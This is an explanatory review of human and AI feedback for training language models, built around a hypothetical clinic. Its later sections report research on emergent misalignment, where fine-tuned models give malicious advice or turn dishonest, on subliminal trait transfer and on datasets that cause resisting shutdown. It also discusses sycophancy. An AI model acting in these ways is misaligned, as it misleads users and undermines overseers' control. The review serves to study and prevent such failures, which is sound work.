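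The time a judgement takes depends as much on the length and difficulty of the task as on the format. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate a picture's caption, and comparing captions was only slightly faster. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute to judge each item and about five more minutes to explain their reasoning aloud afterwards. Those explanations were the most useful data for predicting each person's later judgements, but the same money would buy about six times as many plain judgements. Scores may add little to a plain preference. In a data analysis in *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, the choices alone held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' collective preference.

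A larger budget does little against a bias that the annotators share. Suppose 60% of patients would prefer the shorter of two replies, but the annotators have a weakness for length, and only 45% of them choose it. If the clinic estimates the patients' preference from n labels, the expected squared error is:

0.15² + (0.45 × 0.55) / n

The first term, the squared bias, does not depend on n. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 reduces the typical error only from 15.8 percentage points to 15.0, while the bill, at 7.8 cents a label, rises from about $8 to $780. The larger sample could even do more harm by making the clinic confident of the wrong answer, when 100 labels would have left it unsure which reply people prefer.

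### What annotators reward without meaning to

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of length most directly. Their better versions were usually longer, so a lawyer who just preferred long documents would have looked like a good judge. The team generated new versions of the weaker documents to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and lawyers who had taken part before judged 300 of these reversed pairs. The team estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' 17-point advantage over a coin toss was associated with length. Subtracting that share leaves about 6 points and puts the comparisons at 56%, close to the checklist's 54%, though length may have helped the checklist scores too. Yang and colleagues point out that favoring longer documents need not be a bias, because a good legal analysis often has to be long to cover the exceptions.

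Other studies found a smaller effect of length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the preferred answers in its data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and that length alone was not enough to tell them apart. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for length in either format, but they had capped Alpaca's answers at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which left little room for such a preference to appear.

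*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies even a small skew towards length in the labels. The skew is also difficult to remove. Two attempts to stop reward models from relying on length made them worse at predicting people's choices, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer. The paper also argues that a reward model that can no longer use length will rely on other features that go with quality, most probably a confident tone and agreement with the user. It is harder to tell how much annotators themselves reward confidence, because a confident answer is often also correct.

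Several researchers have blamed annotators for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested the idea on three datasets of human comparisons, using messages in which the user made a claim. The preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally validating, and in one the average difference was almost zero. The difference was often largest where the user deserved agreement.

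So annotators do not seem to prefer flattery in general, but a model could still learn to flatter from their judgments. If most users in the data are right, answers that agree with them will usually be better, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement instead of accuracy. The clinic would notice this only when a patient was wrong about something, such as a dose. It could reduce the risk by adding pairs in which the patient is mistaken and the better reply corrects her.

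### Labels from AI models

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises an early result that AI feedback could match or surpass human feedback for summaries and dialogue. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority of three workers 60.5% of the time, almost as often as a fourth worker did. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and agreement between people and models was as high as 90%. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an AI judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese on about 100 pairs per language. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66, and when the judge and the speaker both picked a winner, they picked the same one about nine times out of ten.

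Gienapp and colleagues got very different results. GPT-4o's judgements of the search answers were fairly stable when the team swapped the order of the two answers, with an alpha of at least 0.64 for overall quality, depending on the prompt. But its agreement with the crowd on overall quality was below 0.1. GPT-4o also seemed to give one general judgement of each pair for all seven questions, while the crowd distinguished between the questions. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones can also differ from human judgement in expert work. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the legal documents, its quality rankings had a correlation of only 0.38 with the lawyers' rankings. The correlation was 0.61 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, so a more powerful model does not necessarily agree more with experts.

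AI labels are therefore most likely to match crowd workers when the question is broad and people mostly agree on the answer. That is probably true of sorting the clinic's archive into billing, bookings and medical questions, but it may not be true of judging which of two replies explains a risk more clearly.

Price is rarely an obstacle to using labels from a language model. Bansal and colleagues paid GPT-3.5 0.6 cents for a rating and 1.3 cents for a comparison, asking the model twice for each comparison. Gienapp and colleagues paid 0.4 cents for a label from GPT-4o, and Lambert's estimate for 2026 is less than a cent. At 0.4 cents each, labels for all 40,000 messages in the clinic's archive would cost about $170, compared with about $5,000 for ratings from crowd workers.

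AI labels lack independence. In *M-GATE* (2026), three AI judges and three people scored the same 300 items. The alpha was 0.79 to 0.84 between pairs of AI judges and 0.67 to 0.72 between pairs of people. One person's alpha with the three AI judges was only 0.59 to 0.69. The judges agreed more with each other than with this person, even though they came from three different companies. *TaP* found the same pattern, with agreement above 90% among models. Part of this agreement must come from preferences that the models share and people do not, so it is weaker evidence of reliable labels than high agreement normally is. Using three AI judges instead of one would do little to correct those preferences, and testing the trained model with an AI judge would probably not reveal them.

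AI judges are also better at ordering outputs than at deciding whether one is good enough. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two AI judges scored pictures by eight models and put the models in the same order, but one judge's scores were about 0.7 to 1.1 points higher than the other's. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that scores also changed when the researchers changed the number of steps on the scale or mentioned what other readers had thought. One judge's humour ratings fell by almost 8 percentage points on a seven-step scale, though the order of the texts often changed little. If the clinic sent every draft that an AI judge scored 4 or higher, replacing the judge could change which drafts reached patients. The clinic would have to reset the threshold against a few hundred human yes/no labels each time it replaced the judge.

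### When crowd workers ask a language model

A clinic that pays for human labels may get AI labels anyway, since a worker can paste the task into a chatbot. Gienapp and colleagues had this problem when they hired 34 people to write answers to search questions, even though they had forbidden language models and told the workers that keystrokes and pasting would be recorded. They replayed every writing session to look for sudden jumps in length or a complete lack of typing errors. A pilot had exposed several cases of AI use, and the team had to collect 86 answers again because of spam or writing tools, in addition to the 903 it kept.

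Such checks are much weaker for labels, because a comparison ends in one click and leaves no typing to inspect. Researchers can measure how long workers take, as Gienapp and colleagues did when they rejected questionnaires finished in under ten minutes. They can also track the mouse. *Tracing How Annotators Think* checked how many of the words each participant had moved the pointer over. But a patient cheat can pass both tests. Cheating may even raise agreement between workers, the usual check on quality, because two workers who consult the same chatbot will agree with each other more than two who read the answers themselves. A correction like the one Gienapp and colleagues used could therefore discard the honest workers.

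However, using AI openly can improve labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators could use search engines and leading language models to check answers. Their labels raised a reward model's test score by 3.2 points, compared with 1.1 points when annotators had only AI-written notes about each pair. An annotator who checks a fact with a chatbot still makes the decision, but if the chatbot decides, the clinic pays 8 cents or more for a label worth less than one cent.

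### People who do not live with the result

In all these experiments, the annotators judged answers they would never have to use. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels therefore may not record a preference. Someone who has no view on a difficult question will still click on an answer if the task requires one, and that click will look the same in the dataset as a real preference. If annotators had no preference, averaging over more people or training a separate model for each person cannot recover one.

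The search experiment offers some support. Workers had to name the better answer overall, even when they saw no difference. For about a fifth of the pairs, they reached no majority on most of the seven questions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and agreed no better than chance. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn from noise, so the clinic should let people say that two replies are equally good.

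The annotators also differ from the people who will receive the answers. Gienapp and colleagues recruited native English speakers with an approval rate above 99% on the hiring platform, and the participants in *Generative Interfaces* all had university degrees and regularly used chatbots. The clinic's patients include people who are frightened, in a hurry or reading in their second language. An annotator may prefer the reply with more detail, while a patient with a scan tomorrow needs to find the time and the address. A hired annotator would also have no reason to check the address, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed until the day of the scan.

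## Experiments with experts who edit and approve drafts

In edit-then-approve, a doctor at the clinic who corrects a draft reply both protects the patient and produces a correction that a model can learn from. Both depend on her noticing the mistake. If she misses a wrong dose, the patient gets the wrong dose, whereas the same oversight by a hired annotator makes a dataset slightly worse.

### How many errors doctors catch

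In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care physicians answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors. Between 35 and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited.

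The gap between those figures means that in roughly a quarter of cases, a physician edited a faulty draft and still left the error in. An edit therefore does not show that the editor checked the whole draft.

At a catch rate of one third, if 50 of 1,000 drafts contained a serious error, doctors would catch about 17 and send the other 33. The clinic's training data would then contain 33 dangerous replies that a doctor had approved. The real catch rate could be higher, since doctors know their own patients, or lower, since they may have many more messages to answer.

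The rate of dangerous errors in drafts depends on the model and the patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death. Newer models probably make fewer such errors. But rarer errors may be harder to catch, because a doctor who has approved 200 good drafts in a row has little reason to expect a bad one.

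### The pull of the draft

Anchoring occurs when a draft influences its editor, so that the final version is closer to the draft than what the editor would have written alone. To detect it, researchers need answers written with and without a draft. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, collected both from nine eye surgeons in India, who answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third could change the draft only by giving GPT-4o instructions.

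| | Writing | Editing | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Harmful ratings from other surgeons | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Editing a draft took surgeons about as long as writing an answer, so the time saved came from the drafts they approved unchanged. The averages imply that approving one of these took about 21 seconds on average, which is long enough to read about 60 words but leaves little time to check them.

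Surgeons sometimes left a draft unedited even though they didn't fully agree with it. One said he had approved advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, although he tells his own patients to wait two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Another said the drafts could manipulate doctors' thinking. These are recollections from group discussions, and Sharma and colleagues planted no errors, so the experiment can't measure how often surgeons catch errors. It does show that a model trained on approved drafts would learn advice that surgeons merely tolerate as well as advice they would give themselves.

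The surgeons rated each other's answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They found the answers based on drafts more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the others. Anchoring on a good draft can therefore improve answers, although some of the advantage may come from length. When a patient asked about taking blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery, one surgeon wrote only that she should follow her doctor's instructions.

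Drafts also make doctors' answers more alike, as Hu and colleagues report for the experiment with cancer patients. Some of the eye surgeons welcomed this because a hospital wants all its patients to get the same advice. But if the draft is wrong, several doctors may repeat its mistake, so a second doctor who reviews the same draft is a weaker safeguard than one who answers independently.

Some edits would be more useful than others for training a model. GPT-4o had written that surgeons put no needle in the eye during cataract surgery. One surgeon corrected this to say that some steps do use needles, while another had the sentence removed. Both versions are safe to send, but only the first contains the right answer. Overall, the surgeons made 63 deletions, mostly of unnecessary detail, and 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous statements, so a model trained on their edits would mainly learn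 to be brief.

### Remedies for anchoring

A doctor who writes her own answer before seeing the draft can't be anchored by it. She could then use the draft to check for anything she forgot, which was the surgeons' main worry about writing from scratch. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a similar idea on 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. People relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the design made them think for themselves, for example by having them decide before they saw the suggestion, but they liked the most effective designs least. Writing first would also lose the time savings, since the eye surgeons needed 52 seconds to write an answer and would then have to read the draft as well.

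Highlighting doubtful passages takes less time, but its usefulness depends on what the program highlights. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting on 30 programmers who worked with AI-written code. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the program highlighted the parts that a separate model predicted they would edit. Highlighting the parts that the AI had been least likely to write was no better than highlighting nothing. The clinic could likewise use past edits to highlight the kinds of sentence that doctors often correct. But the program would never highlight an error that doctors habitually miss, and they might be even less likely to check a sentence that isn't highlighted.

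Neither experiment involved medical letters. Until someone tests these remedies by planting errors in drafts that doctors review, the clinic should use the slower remedy only for replies where a mistake could injure a patient, such as those about blood thinners.

### Drafting tools in daily use

Three hospitals offered AI drafts to staff answering real patients and measured the results. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteers in San Diego to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who got none. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks,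 Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied 919 replies by 100 physicians at a Dutch hospital.

| Hospital | Replies started from a draft | Time | Length of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 20% on average per clinician | No significant change | – |
| San Diego | – | Reading up 22%, writing unchanged | Up 18% |
| Groningen | 58% | 153 seconds with a draft, 157 without | 54 words with a draft, 34 without |

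In the Groningen figures for time and length, a reply counts as using the draft only if the physician kept a noticeable part of it. Physicians spent less time writing these replies but more time reading before they started. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a larger saving of about 20 seconds per response for clinicians in a study at New York University.

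Clinicians may value drafts for other reasons. In a Stanford pilot, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and staff reported less exhaustion. But staff used only a fifth of the available drafts, fewer than half of the participants answered both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group. Participants may also have reported improvement because they hoped the drafts would help.

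The Groningen team found that physicians kept a noticeable part of the draft in only a quarter of all replies. In those replies, the typical word overlap between the draft and the final reply was 86%, compared with 16% when physicians began with a blank page. This difference doesn't measure anchoring, because physicians presumably chose the drafts they already agreed with.

Examples from San Diego suggest that doctors check medical advice more carefully than courtesies. One draft told a patient with a sore elbow that an x-ray might be necessary. The physician kept the opening sentence, which mentioned the patient's knee rather than elbow, but replaced the advice with a warning that an x-ray was unlikely to show much. In another reply, the physician kept the pleasantries and rewrote much of the rest. The team published only three examples, so it's unclear how often this happened.

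Clinicians in live use also seem to leave far fewer drafts unedited than the eye surgeons in the experiment, who left 76% unchanged. In one hospital pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. The difference makes sense because the surgeons answered general questions, whereas a doctor in a clinic answers a patient whose history may not be in the draft. The doctor can also ignore the draft, while participants in the editing group had to delete it if they didn't want to use it.

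These hospitals all used GPT-4, so their results may understate how useful drafts from current models are. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) had clinicians rate answers to 51 messages. The clinicians scored answers from two models run by the institution higher than drafts from the tool built into its records software, and thought those answers would need less editing. Nobody timed the edits, though, and some clinicians still had concerns about the models' recommendations.

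### What models learn from doctors' replies

A doctor's reply is useful training data only if a model can learn from it how to answer other patients. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, fine-tuned models on 144,000 patient messages and the replies clinicians at an American hospital had sent. They then compared the models' drafts with experts' replies to new messages and estimated what an editor would have to add or delete.

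After training, the models wrote less. The share of each draft that matched the expert's reply rose from 7% to 15%, but the share of the expert's reply that the draft contained fell from 26% to 16%, so drafts covered less of what the expert thought necessary. If adding and deleting text take equal effort, the estimated saving in editing work rose from 10% to 14%. DPO on pairs of replies built around the themes that doctors consider important also gave an estimated saving of 14%.

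The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a draft that differs from one clinician's reply may still be good. Even so, these results are a reason not to expect much from stored correspondence. The models were especially poor at asking patients for more information. This matters because a draft that gives advice without asking about symptoms can look finished.

The clinic should at least keep the replies that doctors write from scratch, along with the drafts they didn't use. A doctor may have glanced at the draft first, but she is less likely to have repeated its errors than if she had edited it.

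### Corrections in translation

Translators have corrected machine output for much longer than doctors have. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013), Green, Heer and Manning found that correcting machine translations from English was faster than translating from scratch and gave better results in all three target languages.

Correcting translations may not be the best use of a translator's time when the goal is to train a model. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten students, most of them training as translators, to correct some English-to-German machine translations and only mark the wrong words in others. They trained a translation model on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. For the marked sentences, training raised the probability of the unmarked words and lowered that of the marked ones.

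| | Correcting | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sentence | About five times as long | – |
| Sentences left untouched | 0.3% | 26% |
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Gain in BLEU after training on all sentences | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gain in BLEU for about equal human time | 0.2 | 0.7 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the gains were small compared with the original model's score of 23.9. Three bilingual people compared the new translations with the original model's. They judged 49% better after training on corrections and 43% better after training on markings, but they judged over a third worse with either method.

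Kreutzer and colleagues also tested how much the model gained from knowing which words were wrong. They reduced each corrected sentence to a rating, based on the share of words the translator had changed, and trained the model on those ratings instead. The BLEU gain was again 0.7, and with ratings derived from the markings it was 0.6. This doesn't show that the clinic could replace a doctor's edits with a score from 1 to 5, because these ratings came from detailed work on each sentence, and a score given at a glance might be much noisier. BLEU may also miss improvements that a reader would notice.

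Translators were also subject to anchoring. The machine had turned the name of a program, cadnano, into "Caboano", and the wrong name remained after correction. Kreutzer and colleagues found that when a sentence read well and had more obvious faults elsewhere, people often missed changes in meaning, which are the same kind of mistake as a wrong dose in a polished letter.

But the student translators also changed sentences that were already good. They left almost no sentences unchanged, whereas the eye surgeons approved most drafts without edits. Their different tasks probably explain much of this gap, since the students were there to correct sentences and the surgeons to answer questions. The clinic therefore can't use the number of edits to measure quality without considering what it asked people to do.

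Corrections can also be useful without training a model on them. *LangMark* (2025) collected nearly 207,000 corrections by professional translators of marketing texts in seven languages. For each new sentence, a program found the 20 most similar earlier ones and showed a language model how translators had translated them. With these examples, GPT-4o improved the output of a specialised translation system in every language except Portuguese. Without examples, even the best models struggled to do so. A clinic with a few hundred good edits could try this before paying for fine-tuning.

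### Written criteria instead of edits

A doctor can also write down what a good reply must contain. Such a list of scoring criteria is called a rubric. Suppose a patient on blood thinners asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The doctor might give 10 points for warning about bleeding, 5 for suggesting a safer painkiller, and −8 for telling the patient to stop taking her blood thinner. The score is:

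score = points for all criteria met / highest possible points

A reply that warns about bleeding but also tells the patient to stop her medicine scores (10 − 8)/15, or about 0.13. An edit corrects one draft, whereas an AI judge can apply this rubric to every reply the model writes to the same question. The rubric also records why a reply is bad, which the surgeon's deleted sentence about needles did not.

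OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the largest medical example, with 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 physicians. Physicians also judged answers against a smaller set of criteria that several physicians had agreed on, but they still often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. GPT-4.1 matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas, which supports using AI judges for clearly worded criteria. If the clinic asks only one doctor whether a reply explains a risk clearly enough, her verdict may depend more on her own standards than on the reply, since experts differ so much.

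The same project tested whether physicians could improve on AI answers. They slightly improved answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models but, on average, couldn't improve those from its April 2025 models. The scores depended on rubrics and an AI judge, which may have undervalued a physician's decision to shorten an answer. An average is also a poor measure of rare, dangerous errors. Still, the result suggests that doctors should concentrate on facts a strong model couldn't know or might get wrong, rather than polish every draft.

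Rubrics can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge check a model's answers against a rubric for each question, and trained the model to earn more points. On part of HealthBench, this model scored about 30% higher than one trained on a judge's overall ratings. But language models had written the rubrics using reference answers, so the result doesn't show how much a doctor's own rubric would add. The test also used rubrics, which favours a model trained to satisfy them. A model trained this way could learn to mention everything that might earn a point, and so write long letters like those the eye surgeons kept cutting.

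Rubrics alone don't make experts' judgements reliable. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, lawyers identified the version intended to be better less often with a detailed checklist than by simply comparing two documents. A rubric works best when its criteria cover the differences that matter, such as whether the reply warns about bleeding.

### What an expert hour buys

The measured times allow a rough comparison. The times for translators are estimates from a difference of 42 seconds between correcting and marking.

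| Work | Time per item | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon reviews draft answers (Sharma and colleagues) | 28 seconds | 129, about 30 of them edited |
| Surgeon writes answers, same study | 52 seconds | 69 |
| Translator corrects sentences (Kreutzer and colleagues) | About 52 seconds | 69 |
| Translator marks errors, same study | About 10 seconds | 340 |
| Lawyer compares two documents (Yang and colleagues) | 1.9 minutes | 32 |
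| Lawyer scores a document against a checklist, same study | 4.7 minutes | 13 |

The rows for different professions aren't comparable, because a legal analysis takes much longer to read than an answer about eye drops. None of these studies had the same experts spend an hour on each of edits, comparisons and rubrics, then trained a model on each type of feedback and compared the results. They also don't report how long a doctor needs to write a good rubric.

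The doctor at the clinic has to answer her patients anyway, so her edits provide training data without taking extra time, unlike comparisons and rubrics. The table doesn't include this advantage. The extra time is easiest to justify for a rubric on a question that comes up every week, since the clinic can reuse the rubric for each new model. Comparisons are more suitable when the doctor can recognise the better reply but can't say in advance what would make it better.

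The largest gap in the evidence is how often doctors catch errors in daily work. The hospital studies measured seconds, words and clicks but included no planted errors, so nobody knows how many mistakes their doctors missed. The clinic could measure this by occasionally adding a draft with a known error to a doctor's queue, if the software stops the reply before it reaches a patient.

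## Experiments on human review of fine-tuning data

If the clinic fine-tuned its assistant on a batch of 1,000 approved replies, the 33 dangerous ones that doctors had missed could affect every answer it wrote afterwards. The effects may also appear in unrelated subjects, where people would be unlikely to look for them. For example, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic dropped some training on business skills and on dealing with hostile agents because it had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. This probably made the next model somewhat worse at resisting certain attacks, a decline that *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, attributes to the missing training.

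### Narrow errors with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that the assistant had answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. The trained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the training subject and that isn't just a loss of ability.

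In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked the trained models 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly could rob a bank.

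Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of request did not become misaligned, so the errors caused the misalignment, not the narrow subject. Betley and colleagues also tried a version in which users asked for insecure code to teach security. According to *Emergent Misalignment and Emergent Alignment*, a forum commentary, this removed the misalignment completely. The intentions an answer implies therefore seem to matter as well as its content, so reviewers should read each reply together with the message it answers.

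Wang and colleagues found a plausible mechanism by comparing the models' internal activity before and after training. One feature, which normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, had become more active in all the misaligned models. Suppressing it reduced the misalignment. They think a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, including their other behaviour.

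Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which excluded absurd answers, because models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Still, reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

### How few bad examples are enough

Several teams have mixed good and bad examples to find the smallest share of bad ones that does damage. Wang and colleagues varied the share within a set of 6,000 examples. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) also trained GPT-4o on mixtures. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added bad medical answers to a set of ordinary instructions. It measured honesty by whether a model, under pressure, contradicted what it otherwise gave as true.

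| Study | Model and bad examples | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, insecure code | 75% | Mild misalignment |
| Same | GPT-4o, subtly wrong health advice | 25% | Mild misalignment |
| Same | GPT-4o, either kind | 5% | No misaligned answers, but the internal feature was more active |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | GPT-4o, incorrect answers | 10% | Sharp drop in accuracy and safety |
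| Hu, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, bad medical answers | 1% | Honesty score 25% lower |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B, bad medical answers | 1% | Honesty score 8% lower |

The 33 missed replies would make up about 3% of the clinic's batch. That is more than the share that made Qwen less honest, but less than the shares that visibly damaged GPT-4o. The clinic's risk may be lower than the table suggests, because the missed replies would be scattered mistakes, whereas these experiments mostly used deliberately wrong answers.

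There is no single safe threshold for bad data, partly because the studies measured different things. Some figures are also noisy. Hu, Wang and colleagues report that Llama needed about 30% bad data before it clearly got worse on a separate test of deception. But its deception rate was 26% with no bad data, 31% with 30% and 27% with 50%, so the apparent threshold could be chance.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) is more reassuring. It found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned their task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. This is hard to reconcile with the dishonesty in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, unless dishonesty under pressure is a separate effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*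 makes the similar point that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can be misaligned in entirely different ways.

The clinic can't rely on ordinary data to offset the bad examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat data reduced misalignment slightly for some kinds of bad advice but did not remove it. User feedback can also introduce bad examples. When Hu, Wang and colleagues let a model train on its conversations with simulated users, the model became markedly less honest even when only 10% of the users were biased. A clinic would take a similar risk if it trained on patients' thumbs-up ratings without reading the conversations.

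### Data that look harmless

Even data without errors can have odd effects. Researchers trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to behave as if it were in the 19th century.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger case, which they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
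2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers.
3. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says "cat" far more often than before.

Nief and colleagues reproduced this effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. They saw it when they used LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was usually strongest when the addition was of medium size, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The standing instructions also had to match between training and testing. Students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with instructions that named ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in up to 98% of their answers when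 tested with the same instructions, but in at most about 13% when tested without any.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. But a clinic would probably use LoRA because it is cheap, and would naturally give the assistant the same instructions in training and in use, so it would meet both conditions. None of these experiments tested letters that a model drafted and a nurse corrected, so it's unclear whether traits could pass through them.

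A reviewer who reads examples one by one can only judge whether each is correct and appropriate. She could correctly approve every list of numbers and still miss the effect, which comes from patterns across thousands of lists. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists can judge a dataset as a whole. They showed machine learning researchers ten examples from each dataset, let them open all 150 or so, and asked which of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or seeming distressed, the dataset would cause. One dataset that fooled the AI auditors consisted of everyday questions, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

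The 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset caused in 63% of trials. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. The best language model scored 86%, but this overstates its skill, because when it missed the behaviour that a dataset was built to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Giving that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers did.

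Ye and colleagues chose datasets with side effects, many of them hard to predict, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary data cause trouble. The researchers also looked beyond the first ten examples in only 35% of trials, and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset. But they had a list of possible behaviours to choose from, which a nurse reading last month's letters would not have.

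Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data contains no hidden pattern and no bad examples for a reviewer to find. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), training on ordinary human-written data raised the harmfulness score of a small Llama model by 1.93 points in one condition, compared with an average of 0.06 for data written by language models. This is possibly because human writing differs more from the model's own, so learning it changes the model more and weakens its safety training. Wang and colleagues also saw GPT-4o become slightly incoherent and misaligned after a few steps of training on harmless human data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports misalignment from aligned data, with a consistent pattern across three tasks and four models.

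### Asking about safety separately

Reviewers can still catch visibly unsafe examples, and they do this better when they have to judge safety separately. Suppose a patient on blood thinners asks about ibuprofen. Reply A gives clear instructions for taking it but doesn't mention bleeding, while reply B only tells the patient to ask a pharmacist. A doctor who has to pick one may choose B because A is dangerous, or A because B is useless. The choice alone doesn't show how the doctor weighed safety against usefulness. If both replies are dangerous, the less dangerous one still enters the data as "preferred", because a comparison only ranks the replies against each other.

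Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split the question. Their annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and it counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the answers twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model r. The safety labels and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model c, with the loss:

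loss = −log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · c(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · c(less harmful))

Here s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two fix the zero point, because they push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and that of safe answers below it. Ideally, training would then look for the most helpful model whose every answer has a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues could not enforce this for every possible answer, so they limited the average instead:

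maximise the average of r(A), subject to: average of c(A) + d ≤ 0

The number d sets a safety margin. In practice, training minimises −(average r) + λ · (average c + d), where λ is the weight on safety. The program raises λ while the model breaks the limit and lowers it once the model is back within the limit. With a single ranking, the annotators' choices fix how much helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm, and the developer can't change that afterwards.

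A limit on the average cost can still allow a dangerous reply. With d at 3, nine replies with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 just meet the limit, although the tenth could injure a patient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within even this limit.

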